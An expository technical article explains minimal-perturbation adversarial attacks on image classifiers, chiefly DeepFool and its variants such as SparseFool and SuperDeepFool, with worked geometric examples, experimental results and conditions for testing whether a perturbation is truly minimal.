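# Minimal-perturbation attacks and the weakest direction of a classifier

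## Decision boundaries and the smallest change that flips a label

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. A minimal-perturbation attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier give it a different label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced the best known of these attacks, also called DeepFool. The change that such an attack returns has a size and a direction. Researchers use the size to measure robustness, because a label that a smaller change can flip is more fragile. It is less clear whether the direction is also the one in which the model is most vulnerable.

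Nearly all the experiments use image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that pixel values vary continuously. Gradient-based methods therefore apply directly to images, whereas words can't be changed in such small steps.

### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours, so it is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Most networks then rescale the logits into probabilities that add up to one. This doesn't change the label, because the rescaling keeps the logits in the same order.

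*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where their logits are equal, so that fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0. A tie between "cat" and "dog" affects the label only where no third class scores higher. The boundary of the region with a given label therefore consists of several pieces, one for each neighbouring class, which meet at corners. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, drew two-dimensional slices through such regions for three image classifiers and found the pieces close to flat except at the corners.

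The input gradient of a score has one entry for each input number, giving the rate at which the score rises as that number rises. Together, the entries form an arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient efficiently. An attack needs the gradient of the gap between two logits, because it must close that gap to flip the label. At a point on the decision boundary, this gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, and its direction is called the boundary normal.

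"Smallest" needs a rule for measuring size, a norm, and four are in common use. Suppose a change adds 0.3 to one pixel and takes 0.4 from another:

- ℓ2, the Euclidean length, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞, the largest change to any pixel, is 0.4.
- ℓ1, the sum of the changes, is 0.7.
- ℓ0, the number of pixels changed, is 2. (Strictly this is not a norm, because doubling the change leaves the count as it was.)

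The choice of norm affects what the altered image looks like. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, attacks that keep ℓ2 or ℓ∞ small tend to blur the whole image slightly, while those that keep ℓ1 small tend to change a few pixels heavily, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, so that a model mislabels it although a person would still label it correctly. By 2004 researchers had shown how to get spam past linear filters by changing a few words, starting with those the filter weighted most. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to fool neural networks. One group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported that, for every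 network studied and every image tried, a barely visible change could produce a wrong label. The group thought these inputs lay in rare pockets that random sampling would seldom hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions, and that the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With steps of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. Defences have improved since, but in 2025 NIST still said the problem needed more research.

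### The minimal-perturbation problem

The fast gradient sign method makes no attempt to find the smallest change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that problem as follows, for an input x and a change r:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

They measure r in ℓ2, but any norm works. The r that solves the problem is the minimal perturbation, and its size is the boundary distance at x. For images, one usually also requires every pixel of x + r to stay within the permitted range. Szegedy and colleagues had posed a targeted version, in which the label must change to one particular class. Solving the targeted problem for each wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation solves the untargeted problem.

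Geometrically, the solution is to project x onto the boundary by moving it along a perpendicular to the nearest point. *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) describes it this way and adds that, in practice, the attack only has to move x slightly past the boundary.

Nobody knows how to find the smallest label-flipping change exactly for a deep network at any useful scale. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation hard in general and used an approximation that would be exact if the network's loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest level), which it is not. Thirteen years later, Paiton and colleagues still call an exact solution infeasible for deep networks. Any change that flips the label gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but a nearer part of the boundary may lie in a direction that the search never tried.

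*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two main families. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label. Fixed-budget attacks set a maximum size for the change and search within that limit for the one that causes the greatest error.

### A linear case with numbers

The smallest change that flips the label is easy to find when the gap between two logits is a linear function of the input. Suppose the input x has two coordinates, and let f be the winning logit minus the rival logit. Suppose also that f equals 10 at x and has gradient w = (3, 4) everywhere. A change r = (r₁, r₂) to the input alters f by 3r₁ + 4r₂, and the label flips once f has fallen by 10.

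For a step of a given Euclidean length, moving straight against the gradient lowers f the most. Each unit travelled in that direction, −(0.6, 0.8), lowers f by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the boundary is 10/5 = 2 away. The minimal perturbation is therefore (−1.2, −1.6), which lowers f by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. The general formula is r = −f(x)w/‖w‖², which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use as the building block of DeepFool.

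If only the first coordinate can change, each unit of change lowers the score by 3, so the label flips after 10/3 ≈ 3.33 units. Changing only the second coordinate flips it after 2.5 units.

The smallest change depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ it moves both coordinates by the same amount, 10/(3 + 4) = 1.43. In ℓ1 it moves only the coordinate with the largest weight and has size 2.5. Early attacks on spam filters chose words in a similar way. In ℓ0 the smallest change has size 1, because changing either coordinate is enough if nothing limits how far it moves.

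Real images are so fragile because they contain many numbers, which an example with two coordinates can't show. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if an input has n numbers and the weights have average magnitude m, changing every number by ε, each with the right sign, moves the score by εmn. For an image with 150,000 numbers and weights of average magnitude 0.01, changing every number in this way by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, moves the score by about 5.9. Changing only one number of average weight by the same amount moves it by about 0.00004.

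With more than two classes, each rival has its own gap to the winner. The runner-up need not have the nearest boundary, because the distance to a boundary is the gap divided by the rate at which it can close. If the example had a third class that trailed the winner by only 6, and the gradient of that gap had length 2, its boundary would be 6/2 = 3 away, farther than the boundary of the class that trails by 10.

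### Distance along one direction

The figure of 3.33 for the first coordinate is an example of a directional distance: how far one must go from x along a fixed direction before the label changes. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, built an attack on this quantity. For a direction v of length 1 they define

g(v) = the smallest t > 0 such that label(x + tv) ≠ label(x)

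and then search for the v that makes g(v) smallest. The definition needs no logits or gradients, only labels, and it is still in use in work such as *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). To measure g(v), one walks outward in small steps until the label changes and then repeatedly halves the last interval. Halving without the walk is safe only close to a known crossing, as a footnote in *Sign-OPT* (2019) warns, since a long line can leave the original class, re-enter it and leave again.

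For a flat boundary, directional distances follow a simple rule. Let the boundary lie at Euclidean distance R from x, and let v make an angle φ with the normal that points from x towards the boundary. A walk of length t along v brings one closer to the boundary by t cos φ. The crossing comes when t cos φ = R, so

g(v) = R / cos φ

In the linear example, the negative first axis has cosine 0.6 with the direction −(0.6, 0.8), so the distance to the boundary along it is again 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33. The diagonal, which was the best direction in ℓ∞, has cosine 0.99 and reaches the boundary after 2.02. At 60 degrees from the normal, the distance is twice what it is along the normal, and at 90 degrees or more, the path never reaches the boundary.

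Small errors in direction barely change the distance to the boundary. Along a direction 10 degrees off the normal, the boundary is only 1.5% farther away than along the normal, so an attack can find a nearly perfect boundary distance and still get the direction noticeably wrong.

The rule explains why random noise does so little harm. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal, with a cosine of roughly 1/√d. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flat boundary is about √d times as far away along a random direction as along the shortest path. That factor is 28 for the 784-pixel MNIST digit images and about 400 for the large photographs in their experiments. Szegedy and colleagues' results on digit networks are consistent with this. For one small network, tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to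 zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

Real boundaries are curved, and Fawzi and colleagues also bounded the error this causes in the cosine rule when the boundary is a circular arc in the plane of the walk. If the circle's radius is 100 times the shortest distance to the boundary, the true distance in a direction 45 degrees from the normal is between 0.6% below and 2.3% above the rule's value. At 75 degrees, the range widens to between 9% below and 31% above. The rule is therefore reliable near the normal and less so at larger angles, and it becomes unreliable faster when the boundary is more strongly curved.

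### What "weakest" could mean

If the weakest direction is the one with the smallest directional distance, the exact minimal perturbation points along it by definition. Let r be the smallest change that flips the label. No shorter change in any direction can flip it, so the directional distance along r is exactly ‖r‖, and no other direction has a smaller one. This holds for both flat and curved boundaries, provided that the same norm measures the change and the distance. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the smallest change need not be unique, and when it isn't, several directions are equally weak.

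One remaining question is whether real methods find the minimal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that DeepFool proceeds greedily and may miss the optimum, although the perturbations it found were very small and they believed them to be good approximations. A better search could show that DeepFool missed the minimum for a given image by finding a smaller perturbation.

The other question, which better search methods cannot answer, is whether the nearest boundary is the right thing to look for. Someone defending a malware filter may worry less about the smallest change that causes an error than about how confidently wrong an attacker can make the filter within some limit on changes. The attacks in *Wild Patterns* aim for such confident errors. One could also call a direction weak if the network's outputs react most strongly along it, whether or not a boundary is near. *Adversarial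 Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) measures how far that definition agrees with the boundary-based one. For a network with 784 inputs, its method found seven directions of strong response without using any labels. Removing those seven components from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing seven random ones eliminated almost none. The overlap is large for so few directions, but it is incomplete.

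## How DeepFool searches for the boundary

The formula r = −f(x)w/‖w‖² gives the exact minimal perturbation when the score gap f is linear. In a deep network, f is nonlinear, so its gradient changes from point to point. DeepFool therefore applies the formula repeatedly. At each step, it treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to where the boundary would be under that approximation, and recomputes the gradient there.

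### Two classes

Suppose that a classifier has only two classes and that the sign of f decides the label. Starting from x₀ = x, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Compute f(xᵢ) and its gradient ∇f(xᵢ).
2. Replace f by its linear approximation at xᵢ, which is f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·(y − xᵢ) at a point y. The points where this equals zero form a flat surface, the linearised boundary.
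3. Project xᵢ onto that surface with the step rᵢ = −f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², and set xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.
4. Stop if the sign of f has changed. Otherwise return to step 1.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. The points often converge to the boundary itself, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the sum by 1.02 to push the image across it.

A small example shows the algorithm at work. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, which is positive outside an ellipse and negative inside it, and start at (4, 2). The gradient there is (8, 16), so the first step is −28/320 × (8, 16) = (−0.7, −1.4). The next steps follow in the same way:

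| Steps taken | Point | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) | 28 |
| 1 | (3.30, 0.60) | 8.33 |
| 2 | (2.47, 0.00) | 2.12 |
| 3 | (2.05, 0.00) | 0.18 |
| 4 | (2.00, 0.00) | 0.002 |

The points approach (2, 0) from outside the ellipse without crossing it, and the extra 2% moves the last one inside. Without the extra 2%, the total change is (−2, −2), with length 2.83. The nearest point on the ellipse is (1.87, 0.36), which is 2.69 from the starting point. DeepFool's perturbation is therefore about 5% longer than the shortest one, and its direction differs by 7 degrees.

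The error comes from how the steps add up. The gradient at the start points too steeply towards the first axis, so the first step leaves the shortest path. Each later step takes the shortest route from the current point to the linearised boundary, without taking the original input into account.

### Newton's method with too many unknowns

DeepFool's two-class algorithm is much older than adversarial examples. Newton's method solves an equation f(x) = 0 in one unknown by following the tangent line at the current guess to zero and taking that point as the next guess. A two-class image classifier gives one equation with thousands of unknowns. Such an equation is called underdetermined because it usually has many solutions, which here are the points on the boundary. The linear approximation also equals zero along a flat surface, so the method needs a rule for picking the next guess from that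 surface. DeepFool picks the point closest to the current guess. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this is Newton's method for underdetermined equations, also called the normal flow method. *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method* (Polyak and Tremba, 2017) traces its explicit form to a 1966 paper by Ben-Israel.

This ancestry helps to explain why DeepFool needs so few steps. Polyak and Tremba's analysis uses two constants: L limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place, and μ is a lower limit on the gradient's length. Let δ = L|f(x₀)|/(2μ²). If δ is below 1 and both limits hold over a large enough region around the start, their bound for full Newton steps amounts to

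|f(xₖ)| ≤ |f(x₀)| · δ^(2ᵏ − 1)

With δ = 1/2, the score gap falls to at most 1/2 of its starting value after one step, 1/8 after two and 1/128 after three. The condition on δ fails when the gap is large, the gradient is small or the function bends sharply. Polyak and Tremba shorten the early steps in these cases, but DeepFool always takes the full step.

Many networks also have kinks, places where the gradient jumps. In *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations*, Pinta (2025) proved a similar result for functions with kinks, under conditions on how well the linear approximations behave near the solutions. If the method starts close enough to the set of solutions, its distance to that set shrinks by a larger and larger factor at each step.

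These theorems concern whether the method reaches the boundary, but leave open whether it reaches the nearest part. Polyak and Tremba write that their method finds just one of many solutions and that they can't guarantee it is the closest to the starting point. They list an algorithm for finding the closest one as a subject for future research.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the algorithm must also choose which piece of the boundary to aim for. In a linear classifier the pieces are flat, so the region with a given label is a polyhedron. For every rival class, DeepFool computes the distance to the surface where that class and the original one have equal scores, then projects the input onto the closest surface. For a linear classifier, this projection is the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. No third class can outscore the original one before the input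 reaches that surface, because the third class's surface would then be closer.

For a network, the algorithm builds a new polyhedron from the gradients at each point it reaches. In outline:

```
k₀ ← label(x);  x₀ ← x;  i ← 0
while label(xᵢ) = k₀:
    for each class k other than k₀:
        gapₖ ← logit of k₀ at xᵢ − logit of k at xᵢ
        wₖ   ← gradient of logit k − gradient of logit k₀
    choose the class l with the smallest gapₗ / ‖wₗ‖
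    rᵢ   ← (gapₗ / ‖wₗ‖²) wₗ
    xᵢ₊₁ ← xᵢ + rᵢ;  i ← i + 1
return 1.02 × (r₀ + r₁ + …)
```

Suppose class B's logit is 1 below the winning class's, and the gradient difference for B is (1, 0), with length 1. Class C's logit is 2 below the winner's, and its gradient difference is (0, 4), with length 4. C's boundary is closer, at a distance of 2/4 = 0.5 compared with 1/1 = 1 for B, even though B has the second-highest logit. DeepFool therefore steps towards C, by 2/16 × (0, 4) = (0, 0.5). If the logits are linear, this step makes C's logit equal to the winner's and leaves B's 1 below. The 2% overshoot then moves the image just past the boundary, so it is classified as C.

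The same example shows what can go wrong when the logits aren't linear. Suppose C's gap closes quickly at first and then stalls, so that after the step C still trails by 1.5 with a gradient difference of length 1. C's boundary now appears to be 1.5 away. If B's gap is linear, B's boundary is still 1 away, so DeepFool moves towards B next. Because it keeps the earlier half-unit step towards C, the total change is (1, 0.5), with length 1.12, whereas a straight move to B would have had length 1.

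Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned about this greediness. The algorithm takes the step that looks best each time and never revises an earlier one. In one version of their paper, they add that for an image close enough to one boundary, the algorithm behaves as in the two-class case and has the same convergence guarantee. However, it may still converge to the wrong point, as in the ellipse example. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also classes DeepFool as optimal for linear classifiers and as a very effective heuristic for neural networks.

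Practical versions also save time by testing only some of the classes. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes in its standard form, and computing a gradient for each of them at every step is slow. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a software library of attacks, lists the number of classes to test and a limit on iterations among DeepFool's settings. The official DeepFool code tests ten classes by default, according to Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues (2025), in *Improved DeepFool*, so it could miss the nearest boundary if that boundary belongs to a class with a low score and a very steep gradient. They also point out that the code adds 0.0001 to the score gap for numerical stability, which can make a step too long.

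### Other norms

DeepFool needs only a small change to work in other norms. Under the linear approximation, a change r closes the gap to a rival when w·r equals the gap. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, says that w·r is at most ‖w‖_q‖r‖_p, where q = p/(p − 1). Any r that closes the gap must therefore have size at least

‖r‖_p ≥ gap / ‖w‖_q

DeepFool uses the right-hand side as the distance to each rival and picks the smallest. It then takes the step that attains this minimum, which changes coordinate j by

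rⱼ = gap · |wⱼ|^(q−1) · sign(wⱼ) / Σₘ|wₘ|^q

For p = 2 this is the Euclidean projection. As in the earlier linear example, the ℓ∞ step (where q is 1) moves every coordinate by gap/‖w‖₁, and the ℓ1 step moves only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, by gap/max|wⱼ|. The ℓ∞ step looks like the fast gradient sign method, but the score gap determines its size and the difference between two logits' gradients determines its direction. Polyak and Tremba derive the same steps for solving one equation in these three norms.

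The nearest class can depend on the norm. Suppose two classes both score 12 below the current class, with gradient differences of (5, 0) and (3, 3). In ℓ2, the first is nearer, at 12/5 = 2.4 compared with 12/4.24 = 2.83 for the second. In ℓ∞, the first is still at 2.4, but the second is nearer at 12/6 = 2, because an ℓ∞ perturbation can change both coordinates by its full size.

### The 2015 experiments

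Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six image classifiers. Two recognised MNIST digits, two sorted CIFAR-10's small colour photographs into ten classes, and two were pretrained ImageNet networks. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image, then averaged these ratios.

They compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which researchers usually call the L-BFGS attack after its optimisation routine. That attack solves a series of problems that trade the size of the change against its success. The table gives the average relative perturbation for each method, with the time per image in brackets:

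| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
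| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool found the smallest perturbations on every network. For GoogLeNet, the perturbation's norm was on average about 1/500 of the image's norm. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, and it was at least 30 times as fast as the L-BFGS attack wherever the experiment included both. The experiments ran on a 2015 laptop for the four smaller networks and a cheap graphics card for the ImageNet ones.

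The fast gradient sign method was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is an ℓ∞ attack and the table measures ℓ2. It also used one step size for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so it changed easy images far more than necessary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, the fast gradient perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with three and a half to five times in ℓ2.

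The comparison with L-BFGS is a better test of accuracy, because that attack also looks for small ℓ2 changes. Its perturbations were between 4% and 30% longer than DeepFool's, so DeepFool came closer to the minimum. But both attacks follow gradients from the same starting image and may well miss the same nearer piece of boundary, and the experiment had no exact distances to check them against.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also argued that a poor estimate of the minimal perturbation can lead to false conclusions about robustness. They trained the Network in Network classifier further on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, then measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool after each extra pass through the data. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of this training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra pass.

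The size of an attack's perturbation is the true distance to the boundary plus some excess. If training changes the excess, the measured robustness changes even when the boundary stays where it was. A more accurate attack limits this error, which is a good reason to prefer DeepFool to a single gradient step, but DeepFool can still have some excess. Because DeepFool served as the reference in this experiment, a training method that increased DeepFool's excess would have looked like an improvement.

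### Later variants

Most of DeepFool's descendants keep the linearise-and-project step and change the attack's goal. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) designed *SparseFool* to alter as few pixels as possible. The ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet network, almost every time while changing only 0.037% of the pixels on average, but it pushed those pixels far outside the range that an image can store. When Modas and colleagues clipped them back to the permitted range, the success rate fell to 13%.

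SparseFool uses ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool to find a point on the boundary and computes the boundary normal there. It treats the boundary as flat and changes the pixel value with the largest weight in the normal until the image reaches the flat surface. If that value hits its limit first, SparseFool moves on to the value with the next largest weight. If the label still hasn't changed because the real boundary curves away, the procedure starts again from the new image. On MNIST, Modas and colleagues report perturbations 2.9 times sparser than those of an earlier sparse attack, at 4.7 times the speed. *SmoothFool* (2020) also builds on DeepFool but searches for small perturbations that vary smoothly across the image.

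The CleverHans manual describes DeepFool as unable to target a chosen class. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) gives a simple remedy, which is to step towards the target class instead of the nearest one at every iteration. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation*. It also removes the need to compute a gradient for every rival class.

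Labib and colleagues add a minimum confidence that the target class must reach before the attack stops. Without it, the target's average probability in their ImageNet tests was only 0.35, because the attack stops just past the boundary, where the target class is only slightly more probable than any other. Requiring a probability of 0.9 raised the average to 0.94 and made the perturbations about 40% larger. That is a large increase for an attack that aims to find the smallest change, although they call it negligible and it may be hard to see in the image.

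*You Only Attack Once* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed for speed. It picks the class with the largest gradient difference, regardless of how far that class's score trails. In the example with B and C, it would pick a class that trailed by 20 with a gradient difference of length 5, although that class's boundary is 4 away and C's is only 0.5 away. The attack fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy in one iteration for 39% of images, compared with 17% for DeepFool. Its perturbations were slightly larger than DeepFool's, so it is worse for measuring the distance to the boundary.

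Mikołajczyk and colleagues kept DeepFool's goal but changed its steps. Some of their versions use techniques from the optimisers that train neural networks. One adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, and another uses running averages of the gradients, as the popular Adam optimiser does. These versions tended to cross the boundary in fewer iterations but with larger perturbations. On small ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50 network, the Adam-like version's average perturbation was nearly five times DeepFool's. Dividing each step by 1.3 reduced the average perturbation by 13% and increased running time by 17%. Shorter steps let the algorithm correct its direction more often before it crosses the boundary.

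The most useful addition was a refinement at the end. Once the label has changed, the algorithm moves back and forth along the direction of the last step, halving the distance each time, until it locates the boundary. In the same ResNet-50 test, this cut the average perturbation by 23%, though the attack took 2.6 times as long. The reduction ranged from 2% for ResNet-50 on larger pictures to 31% for another network on small ones. The larger reductions far exceed the deliberate 2% overshoot, so DeepFool's last step must often land well beyond the boundary. The refinement corrects only that excess, because it searches along a single line. If an earlier step headed for the wrong part of the boundary, the refined perturbation still ends there.

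## Testing whether a perturbation is really the nearest

Finding the exact minimal perturbation is infeasible for large networks, but showing that a given perturbation isn't minimal is much easier. The nearest boundary point has certain geometric properties, so if a perturbation leads to a point that lacks even one of them, it can't be the smallest.

### Three conditions

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) checks DeepFool against two conditions that a minimal ℓ2 perturbation must meet. Paiton and colleagues give a third condition, which concerns boundary curvature.

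- The endpoint x + r lies exactly on the decision boundary. If it lay past the boundary, a slightly shorter change in the same direction would also flip the label.
- The perturbation is parallel to the boundary normal at the endpoint. If r met the boundary at a slant, sliding the endpoint along the boundary towards the input would shorten it.
- Where the boundary bends around the input, its radius of curvature is at least the length of r. A tighter bend would curl inside the sphere of radius ‖r‖ around the input, so some of the boundary would be nearer than the endpoint.

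A boundary that bends away from the input always meets the curvature condition.

These conditions assume a smooth boundary and no limits on pixel values. If a pixel is already at its maximum, the smallest permitted change may have to deviate from the normal. In ℓ∞, the perturbation should follow the signs of the normal's entries instead of the normal itself.

Checking the angle takes one gradient computation, but measuring curvature requires second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues used networks with a smooth activation function. Many image classifiers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and makes the logits piecewise linear. These classifiers' decision boundaries are flat pieces joined at folds, so a curvature formula gives zero on each piece and misses the folds.

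### A boundary where DeepFool goes wrong

Let f(u, v) = 1 − u − v², with the original label wherever f is positive. The boundary is the parabola u = 1 − v², which wraps around inputs near the origin. At the input (0, 0.1), f is 0.99 and its gradient is (−1, −0.2). DeepFool's first step is therefore

0.99/1.04 × (1, 0.2) = (0.952, 0.190)

This step has length 0.97 and leads to (0.952, 0.290), where f is −0.036. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops. (The extra 2% is left out here.)

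In this example, one can also find the nearest point exactly. The squared distance from the input to a boundary point is (1 − v²)² + (v − 0.1)². Setting its derivative to zero gives 2v³ − v − 0.1 = 0, which has three solutions. At each of them, the line from the input meets the boundary at a right angle. The table compares them with DeepFool's result:

| Endpoint | Distance from (0, 0.1) | Cosine with the normal | Radius of curvature |
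|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, (0.95, 0.29) | 0.97 | past the boundary | – |
| DeepFool shrunk to the boundary, (0.92, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| (0.99, −0.10) | 1.01 | 1 | 0.53 |
| (0.58, −0.65) | 0.95 | 1 | 2.21 |
| (0.43, 0.75) | 0.78 | 1 | 2.95 |

The nearest point is (0.43, 0.75), so DeepFool's perturbation is 24% too long. Shrinking it until it just reaches the boundary still leaves it 20% too long, because most of the error is in its direction, which is 45 degrees away from the shortest path. A high cosine can miss a directional error this large. Here the cosine is 0.95, an angle of only 18 degrees, because it compares the perturbation with the normal at the point DeepFool reached, which differs from the normal at the nearest point.

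The curvature condition rules out (0.99, −0.10), where the radius of curvature is 0.53 and the distance is 1.01. But (0.58, −0.65) meets all three conditions and is 21% farther away than the nearest point overall. It is the nearest point only in its neighbourhood, and no test at the endpoint can show that another part of the boundary is closer.

Starting from (0, 0) gives an even more misleading result. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so DeepFool steps straight to (1, 0), at a distance of 1. This point lies on the boundary, and the perturbation is parallel to the normal there. But the boundary curves toward the input on both sides, with a radius of curvature of only 0.5, so (1, 0) is not the nearest point. The nearest points are (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71), both at a distance of 0.87. DeepFool finds neither of these two equally weak directions, which are about 109 degrees apart, and instead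 moves midway between them.

### DeepFool's perturbations under the same tests

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran DeepFool on 1,000 images with a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied each perturbation by factors between 0 and 1 and recorded how often the scaled perturbation still fooled the network. If the perturbations were minimal, the fooling rate would drop sharply as soon as the factor fell below 1. It dropped sharply only near 0.9, which means many perturbations were about 10% longer than necessary, even in the direction DeepFool had chosen.

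They also shrank each perturbation to the boundary and measured its angle to the normal there. The cosines did not cluster around 1, although they would have if the perturbations had been minimal. In a related test, they measured the cosine at the attack's endpoint, without shrinking the perturbation first. For DeepFool, it was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees) on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a WideResNet.

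The low cosines show that DeepFool's perturbations on the larger networks are not minimal, but they don't reliably indicate how much longer than minimal the perturbations are. By the cosine rule for flat boundaries, a cosine of 0.21 would mean a perturbation nearly five times as long as necessary. But on a WideResNet of the same design, the best perturbations in the same study were about a third as long as DeepFool's. Part of the mismatch may arise because the endpoint DeepFool returns lies past the boundary, where the gradient can point in a different direction.

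### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool, the attack that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built in response, adds one operation to DeepFool. After DeepFool reaches the other side of the boundary, the algorithm computes the gradient w of the logit gap at the endpoint and keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along w:

r ← (r·w / ‖w‖²) w

The projection step treats the boundary near DeepFool's endpoint as a flat surface at right angles to w and takes the shortest path to that surface from the original image. DeepFool's own steps can't correct an earlier detour this way. If the projected point still has the original label, DeepFool runs again from there, followed by another projection. The algorithm stops once a projected point has a different label. A final search along the perturbation can then shorten it so that it ends at the boundary.

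In the parabola example from (0, 0.1), w points along (1, 0.58) at DeepFool's endpoint. Projection changes the perturbation from (0.95, 0.19) to (0.79, 0.46) and shortens it from 0.97 to 0.92. The new point is also past the boundary, so the algorithm stops, and the final search shortens the perturbation to 0.84. That is much closer to the true minimum of 0.78, although the cosine with the normal rises only from 0.95 to 0.96. A second round of projection and shrinking would reach 0.79, but the algorithm has already stopped.

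From (0, 0), DeepFool's perturbation is already parallel to the normal at (1, 0), so the projection has no effect and SuperDeepFool returns the same wrong answer.

With several classes, the label at DeepFool's endpoint determines which boundary the projection uses. If another class has a nearer boundary, the projection still improves the perturbation toward the class DeepFool reached, and only a later run of DeepFool can switch classes.

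Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of combining DeepFool steps with projections on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone had a median perturbation of 0.15 and needed 14 gradient computations per image. Alternating one DeepFool step with one projection gave a median of 0.13, and following each step with three projections gave 0.14. Running DeepFool until the network mislabelled the image before each projection worked best, with a median of 0.10 and 32 gradient computations, and this version became the standard SuperDeepFool. They tentatively suggest that each projection shortens the perturbation, so several in a row can undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

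### What the convergence results cover

The first of the three propositions in *SuperDeepFool*, like the result of Polyak and Tremba, gives conditions under which DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary, but it doesn't determine which boundary point they reach.

Another proposition covers repeated projection without any DeepFool steps. Each projection multiplies the length of the perturbation by the cosine of its angle to the gradient. Either the angle shrinks to zero, so the perturbation becomes parallel to the gradient at its endpoint, or the perturbation shrinks to zero and the attack returns to the original image. Even if the perturbation becomes parallel to the gradient, its endpoint might not be on the boundary.

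The remaining proposition comes from earlier work by Brau and colleagues. For any chosen angle, there is a distance from the boundary within which the gradient at an image differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point by less than that angle. This explains why a single gradient works well for images close to the boundary, but the proposition doesn't specify how close an image must be in a particular network.

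Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge having no guarantee for the two operations combined. The ellipse from the previous section shows how the combination can fail. From (4, 2), DeepFool reaches (2, 0), which projection moves to (2, 2), a point with the original label. The next run of DeepFool reaches about (1.57, 0.62), which projection moves to (2.68, −0.08). DeepFool then returns almost to (2, 0), and the cycle repeats. The nearest point, (1.87, 0.36), lies between the two points DeepFool keeps reaching. The projections overshoot because the boundary bends away from the input with a radius of curvature of only about 0.8, while the input is 2.7 away.

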